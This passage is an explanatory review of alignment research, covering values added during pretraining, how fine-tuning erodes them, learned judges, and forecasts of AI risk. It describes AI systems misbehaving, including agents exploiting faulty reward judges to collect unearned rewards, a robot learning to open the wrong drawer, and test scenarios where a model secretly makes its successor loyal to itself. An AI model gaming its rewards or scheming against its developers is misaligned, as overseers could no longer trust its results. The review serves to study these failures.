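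- Filtering leaves out the documents with the worst scores.
- Conditional training puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. The model learns to predict both kinds, and its users later have it continue from the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training makes the bad sentences less probable.
- Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning give more weight to text with a higher reward.

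Conditional training gave the best balance between reducing faults and preserving capability. It cut the average score for offensive language from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and on most tests the model was about as capable as one with standard pretraining. The two methods from reinforcement learning reduced the faults only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

The researchers then tested starting late, using standard pretraining for the first half or the first nine tenths of the text and adding the markers only after that. For personal details, the average fault score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half, and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Earlier starts gave lower scores, but this may not be due to timing, because those models also saw far more markers. Korbak and colleagues link the improvement to the quantity of feedback. A model can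 also avoid swearing without having anything like a good goal.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values in *Alignment Pretraining*. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model asked to act as an AI assistant might draw on them. To test this, the researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each version learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, from 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

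One version was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, which took out about 9% of the data. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents in the form of news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each document explained why the AI had not done the opposite.

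To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect generalised. They asked every question in eight formats, before and after fine-tuning on more than two million example conversations and about a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers.

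| Training text | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% |

These figures are for the 2,671 questions with matching documents. On questions without them, text about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before fine-tuning and from 29% to 10% afterwards, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

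The choice of text mattered too. Tice and colleagues also tested fiction about kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction helped much less than documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, possibly because most of a novel is about other things.

The 45% for ordinary text is less alarming than it looks, because guessing would give 50% and this model's answers depended more than the others' on the order of the options. The questions test what a model expects an AI assistant to do. A model could score well by learning, as a fact about the world, that AI assistants behave well, without itself aiming to behave well in a long task. The added text also did not protect models against the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code.

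### When should the values arrive?

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the documents. Some models got them only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base training, and others got them in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. The late models saw about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as the models that got it throughout training.

| When the text was added | Well-behaved AI: before / after fine-tuning | Badly behaved AI: before / after fine-tuning |
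|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% / 13.2% | 50.8% / 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% / 24.2% | 67.2% / 44.6% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% / 15.2% | 73.5% / 45.7% |

The researchers conclude that acting in the last 10% captures most of the benefit. Before fine-tuning, it captures the full benefit. After fine-tuning, midtraining alone kept about half of the improvement, or about four fifths when a prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The extra stage at the end kept about nine tenths even without that prompt.

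So a model can learn about the world from 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and learn a good deal about how an AI should behave from half a billion more. That fits Wheaton's view that training can connect behaviour to concepts a model already has. But the models that got the text throughout did at least as well after fine-tuning, so separating the stages had no clear advantage.

The effect of text about badly behaved AI is harder to explain. After fine-tuning, models trained on it throughout pretraining behaved better than models trained on ordinary text, but models trained on it late in pretraining behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to target. This looks like path dependence, but the amount of text about badly behaved AI also differed tenfold between the two versions, and the researchers trained each version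 only once.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found some benefit in waiting to introduce them. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with web text that a filter had rated safe. They added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm, along with examples of refusals, either at the beginning or after 20% or 60% of training. In one set of runs, they also tagged harmful text with a warning marker.

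When the models generated text in the usual way, those that started at 20% or 60% were generally the least likely to comply with harmful requests. After further training on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals, starting at 20% worked best. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may benefit from learning language and facts first, because very early safety training could teach it shallow rules. This sequence is close to Wheaton's favourable order.

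The result was different when software steered the model by discarding the half of its draft continuations most likely to lead to the warning marker. Starting at the beginning of pretraining then worked best, perhaps because the model had more practice linking the marker to harmful text. So the best time to start depended on how people would use the model.

In these experiments, models that started earlier were also trained on more of the added text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount. They took about 10% of the documents in their training set, half of them harmful, and inserted into each a short first-person comment by an assistant with a fixed set of principles. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another on exactly the same comments but only near the end, and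 a third on none of them. All three then had the same fine-tuning.

The models with 3 billion parameters were tested on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model that received them late. The late-comment model did no better than the model without comments. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a fifth as much text, the gap was only about 4 points. Early comments also shifted the model's top values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

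Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Timing therefore seems to matter more for a model's choices in new dilemmas than for its refusals. Early comments did better on the dilemmas only when fine-tuning used answers in the same voice as the comments. Otherwise, the fine-tuned assistant did not take on the values of the character in pretraining.

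Minder and colleagues give the best evidence here that the order of training has a lasting effect on a model. Their more successful model learned about the world and about its trainers' values together, rather than one after the other. This supports Wheaton's conjecture that understanding and goals can safely develop side by side, at least when the model learns both by predicting text.

### How easily fine-tuning can undo it

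Values learned in pretraining are useful only if they survive later training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this on models of up to about 110 billion parameters, using an invented job in which the model chooses one of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

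When the two motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had earlier been trained on documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if those documents were about profit. The fine-tuning examples were the same in both cases, so the earlier documents determined which motive the model learned from fine-tuning. This is the result Wheaton and Carlsmith would hope for.

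The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the right answer matched the other motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The CoinRun agent also changed a lot when 2% of its training levels separated the goal from the proxy. Those few levels corrected the agent's objective, whereas the few decisive cases here overturned the objective the researchers had tried to instil. A model's existing understanding seems to determine its objective mainly when later training is compatible with more than one.

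The models also generalised weakly from the documents. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules but gave no examples of anyone following them.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. Reading about the charter made a different model follow it more often, by 34 percentage points when the model learned from examples but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards and answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason, it often considered the charter's ideas and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheaper option.

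Baines and colleagues added their documents only near the end of base training, so values present from the beginning might hold up better. Minder and colleagues found some sign of this when they trained their models further on chemistry texts. Every model's choices got worse, but the models trained on the comments throughout base training still made better choices than the others. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples reversed most of the decline.

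### Rewarding useful thoughts

Reinforcement learning can also enter pretraining itself. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let a model reason before it predicted the next token and rewarded it for getting the token right. In Nvidia's version, which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) present in *RLP*, the reward depends on how much the reasoning helped:

r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context)

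Here x is the actual next token, p is the probability the model gives it after writing a thought, and p̄ is the probability from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that gets no thought. Suppose the copy gives the right token a probability of 10%. A thought that raises this to 40% gets a reward of about 1.39, using natural logarithms, while one that lowers it to 5% gets about −0.69. The model writes several thoughts for the same passage, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

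This reward measures only how useful a thought is for prediction. If a character in a story is planning a bank robbery, a thought about how to carry it out may get more reward than a thought about why robbery is wrong. The method therefore adds reward to pretraining without adding the trainers' values.

It also changes the order of learning less than its name suggests. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started with models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining and rewarded their predictions of one randomly chosen token per document. This raised a small model's average on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%.

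The method bears on the disagreement between Wheaton and Xu about whether pretraining gives a model a goal. A model that learns to choose its thoughts because they improve its predictions is somewhat more like a system that aims at prediction, which is what Xu feared. But each reward depends on a single token, so the training doesn't encourage the model to aim at anything further ahead. The researchers tested the model's reasoning but not its behavior, so it is unknown how much this matters.

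### Can developers avoid reinforcement learning?

Roger Dearnaley, a writer on AI alignment, thinks developers should align models entirely by training them to predict text. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), he argues that the experiments by Korbak and by a later group have basically solved the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its developers intend. He says the remaining work is the familiar task of preparing good training data.

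Dearnaley starts from a familiar weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that the learner exploits any mistake its rater makes. Developers of the most advanced models can't build a rater much cleverer than the model it rates. When a model is trained to predict text, there is no rater to exploit. If 99% of the training examples show good behaviour, Dearnaley expects the model to behave well about 99% of the time in similar situations, and developers could use several models to check one another. They would also include clearly labelled examples of bad behaviour, then ask the model only for good behaviour.

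The shipping experiment shows a gap in this reasoning. Although 98% of its examples were consistent with the charter, the model mostly ignored the charter, because every example where it conflicted with profit favoured profit. A data set that is 99% good overall may still be mostly bad in the few cases where two motives would lead to different actions.

Byrnes also objected in the comments that the language models of May 2025 were not capable enough for their alignment to matter much to him. He expected reinforcement learning to produce the powerful systems that would matter, such as an AI that could invent a new kind of business and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If such systems need reinforcement learning, a plan that avoids it cannot produce them.

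In response, Dearnaley proposed a way to replace any reinforcement learning scheme. Developers would collect many episodes of the behaviour they want, have a classifier label each one as good enough or not, train a model to predict the labelled episodes, and prompt it to generate good ones. Byrnes replied that nobody could collect episodes of people building a truly new kind of business, because nobody has tried it before. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without studying records of many earlier companies like it. Byrnes argued that Bezos's brain had rewarded its better ideas throughout his life, and that no team of people could label billions of private thoughts.

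Byrnes's attempt at a simple proof failed. He invented a variant of chess and asked how anyone could make a computer excel at it without reinforcement learning. A reader pointed out that an older chess engine with edited rules would probably work. Byrnes agreed and said he should have chosen Go.

Dearnaley accepted that reinforcement learning makes some things easier, and that it might be safe where a rater has no flaws to exploit, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs. But he argued that developers shouldn't use it to teach values. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because rewards for success can change a model's values even if nobody intends it. The charter model, for example, was rewarded only for choosing the right ship.

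A developer could combine the two proposals by instilling values during pretraining and then using reinforcement learning to build ability. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues included a reinforcement learning stage. Minder and colleagues note that some companies already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they list whether pretrained values survive reinforcement learning as an open problem.

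### The five features

| Feature | Values added to pretraining text | Reward for useful thoughts in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Partly: the model learns about the world and the trainers' values together, but before fine-tuning | Yes, if ordinary pretraining comes first |
| Human concepts | Yes, with more of the ones trainers choose | Yes, from the same text |
| Imitation | Yes, including imitation of invented AI characters | Mostly, but reward shapes the thoughts |
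| Goals in words | Yes | Yes |
| Light reward training | Yes in these experiments, but later training could change this | Yes in the amounts tested |

Adding values to the pretraining text clearly weakens only one feature, the order in which a model learns about the world before it learns goals. Models trained this way often did better than models that learned the two in sequence. Mixing the stages can therefore help when the added text uses human concepts and trainers choose it well. We can't tell from these experiments what mixing would do without those concepts, because every model also learned from billions of tokens of ordinary human writing.

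## What a new kind of system could inherit from language models

Each of the five cases keeps a different share of the features that optimists rely on.

| Case | Order | Human concepts | Imitation | Goals in words | Light reward training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by reward from random weights | Probably not | Few | No | Only if they learn language | No | Reward has to supply the skills and the goal together |
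| Video-trained world models given goals later | Yes, for physical goals | Mostly visible ones | In some designs | No | Partly, in some designs | Prediction comes first, but video shows little of what people value |
| Brain-like systems with coded drives | No | Yes, if they have to predict people | No | No | No | The drives act before the system has any concepts |
| Language models that keep learning | Only for concepts from pretraining | Yes, but new ones may not be human | Yes, but it may fade | Mostly | At first | Work brings concepts and rewards that pretraining never covered |
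| Language models given values during pretraining | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | The model learns facts and values together from human text |

Sutton's Oak agent also never stops learning, but it starts without human data and belongs with the first row.

Video-trained world models still learn the world before their goals, but they lack most of the human content found in language models. Language models given values during pretraining keep that content but no longer learn the world first. Agents that learn from reward alone have neither feature. A brain-like system may end up with plenty of human concepts, but it gets them late, and nothing makes it act on them.

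Learning about the world before acquiring goals is easier to restore than human concepts are. Developers could restore that order by delaying the system's goals, as Byrnes's 2023 plan would. But rearranging the stages can't supply human concepts that were missing from the data. Those have to come from people, or from a language model that has already learned from people.

### Would a new method start from nothing?

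Wheaton thinks developers will keep using human text. He says it would take something extreme to make such a useful resource obsolete, and that general-purpose systems could easily include it. He expects even a system built only to automate scientific research to contain a pretrained language component, because it would need some way to take directions and its work would raise ethical questions.

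The history of Go is evidence against his view. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started by imitating human games, which was useful at first. The developers dropped human data when they no longer needed it, and AlphaZero learned without it. This may not happen outside games, but Silver's new company is trying to repeat it for general intelligence.

Pope's argument doesn't depend on what developers do with the text. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he lists eleven ways in which researchers have tried to make AI more capable, many of which sound alarming. Most of them don't work very well, he says, and those that do usually fit with existing alignment methods. Two of his examples show what he means:

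- *Evolved architectures.* A program generates many network designs, keeps the ones that learn best, varies them and repeats the process. The winning design is still a network that trainers can fine-tune with human feedback.
- *Learned optimizers.* One network learns to decide how another network's parameters should change, a job that a fixed formula normally does. Trainers could use it for fine-tuning on human feedback too. If it had practised only on labelled examples, they might have to adjust it first, which Pope counts among "ordinary engineering challenges".

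The last item on his list is a model that rewrites its own future training data. This describes Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles, so an advance that sounds dangerous may be an alignment method.

These examples change how a network learns but not the data it learns from. Human feedback would work on an evolved architecture because that network would also have learned from human text. Pope thinks a mind depends more on its training data than on the details of the learning process. So his argument is reassuring about new architectures and optimizers, but much less so about a system that learns from video or reward alone.

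A reader of Byrnes's work argued more generally that nearly any method lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. The first version of a brain-like system would probably be weak, so its developers would have a reason to combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. The brain may not learn this way, but engineers could modify its algorithm and train it on an enormous amount of human data. The reader was arguing that progress would be gradual, but if developers do build systems this way, early ones would also inherit some human behaviour.

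Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone installs a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. Byrnes thinks the module would get in the way of her learning. Predicting what Bob would say would help her, and it would leave her free to disagree with him. Byrnes concludes that a new method with imitation mixed in would be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

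The reader answered that language models don't work like Alice's module, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other tasks. This seems right, and it suggests that Byrnes underestimates what engineers could get out of human data. But developers will keep imitation only as long as it improves results. If Byrnes is right about what comes after language models, competition would push developers to drop imitation from the most capable systems first.

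### Starting from a language model's weights

The most direct way to inherit from a language model is to copy its parameters (weights) and continue training. The new system starts with all five features, and how many it keeps depends on that training.

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini, Google's language model, to play video games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, then from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. An earlier agent, SIMA 1, had learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary in its gameplay recordings. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate and came close to human players. Gemini's weights may not explain the whole gain, because the team also changed other things, including the training games.

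The agent's handling of unfamiliar instructions is better evidence that it inherited concepts from Gemini. All its game training was in English, yet it followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and went there. Training had connected the agent's movements to concepts Gemini already had, and Wheaton expects fine-tuning to connect a system to the intended goal in much the same way. But a tomato's colour is a much simpler concept than ethical limits, and the games gave the agent little reason to violate any such limits.

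The SIMA Team also found it crucial to keep mixing Gemini's original kind of training data with the gameplay, to preserve inherited abilities such as dialogue and reasoning. Inherited values could fade in the same way, but the team did not test for that. In the shipping experiment, a few contrary examples in fine-tuning made a model mostly abandon its charter. A hybrid agent that spent years learning from profit or exam results could meet many more contrary cases.

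Weights also work only in the kind of network they came from, so a brain-like system with a different structure could not load them. Its developers would have to train it on human text from scratch, and they might see no benefit in doing so. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues' video-trained agent did better than the one they built on a pretrained Google model.

### A language model as the judge

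Developers who can't reuse the weights could have a language model judge the new system's behaviour and use its scores as the reward. Only the judge would understand the goal before training began, so the new system wouldn't get the benefit of learning about the world before acquiring its goals. It also wouldn't inherit the judge's human concepts or understanding of words. Scoring wouldn't give it anything to imitate, so if it started from scratch, all its behaviour would have to come from reward.

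Such judges can teach new skills. SIMA 2 improved at games it had not seen before by practising on tasks that Gemini set and scored. But a judge can also be badly wrong. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) judging whether it had succeeded. The model often reported success too early, and the agent learned to collect these mistaken rewards. Its score rose during training, but it never completed the task.

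Anyone who checked the agent's real success rate would notice that failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight images of the attempt. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14%. The table shows how these figures changed, in percentage points, after training with different rewards.

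| Source of reward | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened and task failed |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a vision-language judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |

With either judge, the robot got better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer more often. Training with Robometer also raised wrong-drawer failures on a real robot arm, from 8% to 24% of trials.

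Robometer passed two checks that developers commonly make on a judge. The robot's success rate rose, and overall the judge scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

### Why gentler training doesn't solve the problem

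Trainers of language models limit the damage from a faulty judge with a penalty for straying from the pretrained model. Luo and colleagues use the mathematics of this penalty to explain their result. Training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting behaviour)

where a larger β means gentler training. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each possible attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes should therefore become more common, at the expense of the low-scoring failures.

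To show the effect of β simply, we can assume that every attempt gets the average score for its type, which is 0.18 for the remaining failures.

| Strength of training | Middle drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Gentle (β = 1) | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| Stronger (β = 0.5) | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Very strong (β = 0.1) | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Gentle training produces fewer wrong-drawer failures only because it produces less skill of any kind. In the real experiments too, these failures became more common at every checkpoint as the robot moved away from its starting behaviour. Very strong training can be worse than the table suggests, because it favours the very highest-scoring attempts. In a simpler set-up that let training choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that guided the robot's movements, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and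 success fell.

Byrnes had described the same dilemma for brain-like systems in *Foom & Doom 2*. He argues that a learned judge breaks under strong optimisation, and that gentle optimisation would leave such a system unable to do anything beyond "writhing around". Unlike a language model, it would have no pretrained abilities for the penalty to protect.

Byrnes imagines someone who works on language models objecting that such a model produces harmless nonsense when it exploits its judge, and asking why a brain-like system that exploits its judge should be dangerous. He answers that today's reinforcement learning is a poor way to create general competence, whereas the brain's version can produce agents that carry out complicated new plans on the first attempt. With a bad reward, such an agent would pursue a strange goal skilfully.

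The robot experiments contain small examples of both outcomes. The nut-assembling agent learned nothing useful. The drawer robot became more skilled and used some of that skill on the wrong object, which is closer to what Byrnes fears. But it had no plans, hid nothing, and started from a policy that could already open drawers.

Some language model developers already avoid learned judges where training is strong. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, it checked the answers with fixed rules instead, because it found that a model might exploit learned judges at large scale. This supports Byrnes's view that such judges work best under gentle training, but developers have no fixed rule for checking whether an action was honest.

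One of Byrnes's readers was more hopeful, because judging is often easier than doing and a judge can be as intelligent as the system it judges. Spam filters, for example, are hard to fool. Byrnes replied that a judge able to follow a powerful agent's plans would have to be a powerful agent with good aims, which nobody knows how to make.

A judge would have particular trouble with a system that never stops learning. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A weaker but trusted AI acting as judge can't assess one of its decisions on its own, because the decision depends on everything the system has learned. To judge the furniture wholesaler's model, for instance, the judge would have to learn about warm accounts. Byrnes worries that learning the same new concepts could change the judge's values too.

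### A repair for the drawer robot

Luo and colleagues found a way to fix their judge, Robometer. After each attempt, software returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, made new images of the scene, and gave them to Robometer. So a robot that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have done nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record.

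They also found a way to predict the problem before training. Developers run the untrained robot, label the results, and check whether the judge scores wrong-object failures above the attempts they compete with. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made it before training in seven. The check takes at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

This is the kind of engineering Pope has in mind. A faulty judge caused a problem, and the researchers explained it, predicted where it would occur and fixed it without a new theory of alignment. But they already knew which failure to look for, and the fix requires a simulator that can put objects back. Even in this simple task, they could not just cancel the reward whenever another object moved, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Someone judging a sales agent could not undo everything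 its instructions had left out, and might not think to check for manipulation through late deliveries.

### From instructions to goals

A language model could also work as a translator. It would turn a user's request into something the new system can pursue, such as a picture of the finished task or a mixture of measurements. Unlike a judge, which scores each attempt, a translator might set the goal once and leave the new system to work towards it. The user could still give goals in words, and the translator would use human concepts to interpret them. The other three features would depend entirely on how developers built the system that received the goal.

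Silver and Sutton's reward network is a translator of this kind. It turns a request to get fitter into measurements such as hours of sleep. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that an agent could raise the sleep figure by drugging its user. A language model would interpret the request as ruling this out, but that doesn't help if it passes on only a number of hours for the agent to optimise. A planner that receives its goal as a picture has the same problem.

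A translator can also lose the meaning of an instruction before the agent acts. Robometer is partly a translator, because it turns an instruction into a score. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so its scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer but not which drawer to open.

The researchers saw the consequences in another task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a similar cube alone. Robometer tended to give higher scores when the robot picked up a cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the share of attempts in which the robot stacked it from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the cubes, training with the same instruction and judge eliminated the mistake.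 A developer who had tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that the robot understood the instruction.

A better translator would make fewer errors of this sort, and language models are improving quickly. The loss of meaning between the translator and the agent is harder to fix. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the new system should treat a language model's knowledge of human values as a first estimate, keep learning what people want, and avoid plans whose value is uncertain. The system would then have access to the language model's understanding as well as the number. But it would need an objective that made it try to get the estimate right, and developers would have to write that objective without the help of imitation.

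### Evidence that would favour each side

The case made by Pope and by the reader who expects hybrids would be stronger if values survived heavy reinforcement learning in a system that started from a language model's weights. Whether values survive it even in language models is still an open question. To test this, researchers could take a model with early training in good values, reward it on long tasks until most of its skill came from reward, and then give it unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The case would also be stronger if developers could repair learned judges without knowing in advance how a system would exploit them, and if the repairs still worked as systems became more capable.

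Byrnes's case would be stronger if a system trained without human data overtook hybrids outside games, since competitors would then have a reason to give up imitation. It would also be stronger if judges were repaired several times and each repaired judge failed in a new way when training became stronger. The case against him would be stronger if a brain-like system became highly capable under gentle training, but nobody has yet built a system of the kind he describes.

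Researchers could run a more direct test with existing methods. They could train two agents with the same flawed reward, one starting from random parameters and the other from a language model's weights, until both were equally good at the task. They could then compare how often each agent exploited the flaw in ways a person would recognise as cheating. If the agent built on the language model cheated much less, and kept doing so as training continued, developers would have good reason to use human text in training whatever system they build next.

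## How much forecasts of a change in method should count

A change of method makes AI more dangerous only if language models are safer than the systems that replace them, and only if the replacements arrive in time to matter. A weighted average combines the two conditions:

risk = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Here *w* is the chance that the first dangerous AI systems keep the favourable features of today's language models, such as human concepts and a tendency to copy people. The chance of a catastrophe is *a* if they keep those features and *b* if they don't. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when someone reads a persuasive forecast and lowers *w* from 0.8 to 0.5.

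| Risk with the features (a) | Risk without them (b) | Overall risk at w = 0.8 | Overall risk at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | 11% | 12.5% |

The change in overall risk equals the change in w multiplied by the gap between a and b. Someone in the first row finds the case for language models convincing, so the forecast adds 15 percentage points to the risk. Someone in the second row thinks the features help only a little, so the same forecast adds 6. LeCun probably belongs in the third row. He expects other designs to replace language models, but he thinks his own design would be safe, so his forecast gives him little reason to worry.

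Forecasts of a new method therefore matter most to the people who are most optimistic about the present one. Few researchers have published figures that fit the formula. Wheaton's estimate of under 1% covers only deceptive alignment, so it is too narrow to use as the value of *a*. Byrnes said in February 2026, with many caveats, that he would put the chance of doom at about 90%. Since he expects the features to disappear, that figure is close to his value for *b*.

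### Why w concerns the first dangerous systems

A system is dangerous, in this sense, if it could cause a catastrophe that people couldn't undo. Suppose language-model systems reach that point in 2030 and a completely different method appears in 2045. If the 2030 systems are badly misaligned, the catastrophe comes before the new method. If they are well aligned, they may be able to help people prepare for the new method. Either way, the new method has no effect on the danger in 2030. Someone can therefore be right that most AI will eventually work differently and still put w close to 1.

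The value of w depends on whether the first dangerous system has the features or lacks them. A forecast about only one of these kinds of system isn't enough to determine w. For example, a sceptic may be sure that language models will never match people at everything, but a system could become dangerous without doing so.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree that the method might change but answer every other question about the future as if it won't. In the formula, this means accepting that w is less than 1 but calculating as if it were 1. The error matters little if a and b are close, but it could hide most of the risk if they are far apart.

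### An estimate from the age of current methods

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses the age of existing methods to estimate how soon a new one might arrive. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more.

One way to derive the rule is to assume that we are looking at a method at a random moment in its life. Suppose it is T years old and a fraction f of its life has passed, with every value of f between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its whole life is then T/f years. It will last at least t more years if T/f is at least T + t, which means that f is at most T/(T + t). Because all values of f are equally likely, the chance of this is simply

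P(lasts at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Alexander dates large language models to the invention of the transformer in 2017, so T is 9. The chance that they last three more years without an equally big advance is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of such an advance within three years is 25%. The same formula applies to the other landmarks on his list.

| Landmark | Year | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% chance within |
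|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Transformers and large language models | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Models that reason before answering | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |

Alexander was answering people who say that human-level AI needs a new method and is therefore too far off to worry about. He thinks the rule, if anything, overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will soon add to that number.

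The rule ignores everything we know about a method except its age, so it is only a starting point. It also measures the size of an advance, while w depends on what the advance does to the favourable features. An advance as large as the transformer could keep all five features if the new network learned from the same human text. Training models to reason before answering was arguably a smaller step, but it brought in much more reinforcement learning, so it may have done more to weaken the features. Alexander's 25% therefore does not estimate the chance that the features disappear.

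His remarks about companies' incentives bear on w more directly. As long as language models improve when companies make them larger, the leading companies don't need a new method and won't risk pursuing one. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, before progress resumes from where it stopped. On this view, a change of method affects w mainly if language models stall before they become dangerous. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who are already making large bets on world models, pure reinforcement learning and other alternatives without waiting for a stall.

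### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, but he doesn't defend this belief in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues there that a much better learning algorithm must exist. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that the algorithm is fairly simple and that nobody has discovered it yet. When people ask him for a date, he tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years".

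He also guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level on about one gaming graphics chip. Going from its first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or less, over zero to two calendar years. These guesses matter as much for w as his date does. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build the new kind of system, so the leading companies' caution would offer little protection. The danger would also follow almost immediately after the method first succeeded.

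One objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that suitcases went without wheels for a long time. In 2025 he also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. His point was that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time and may still turn out to be simple.

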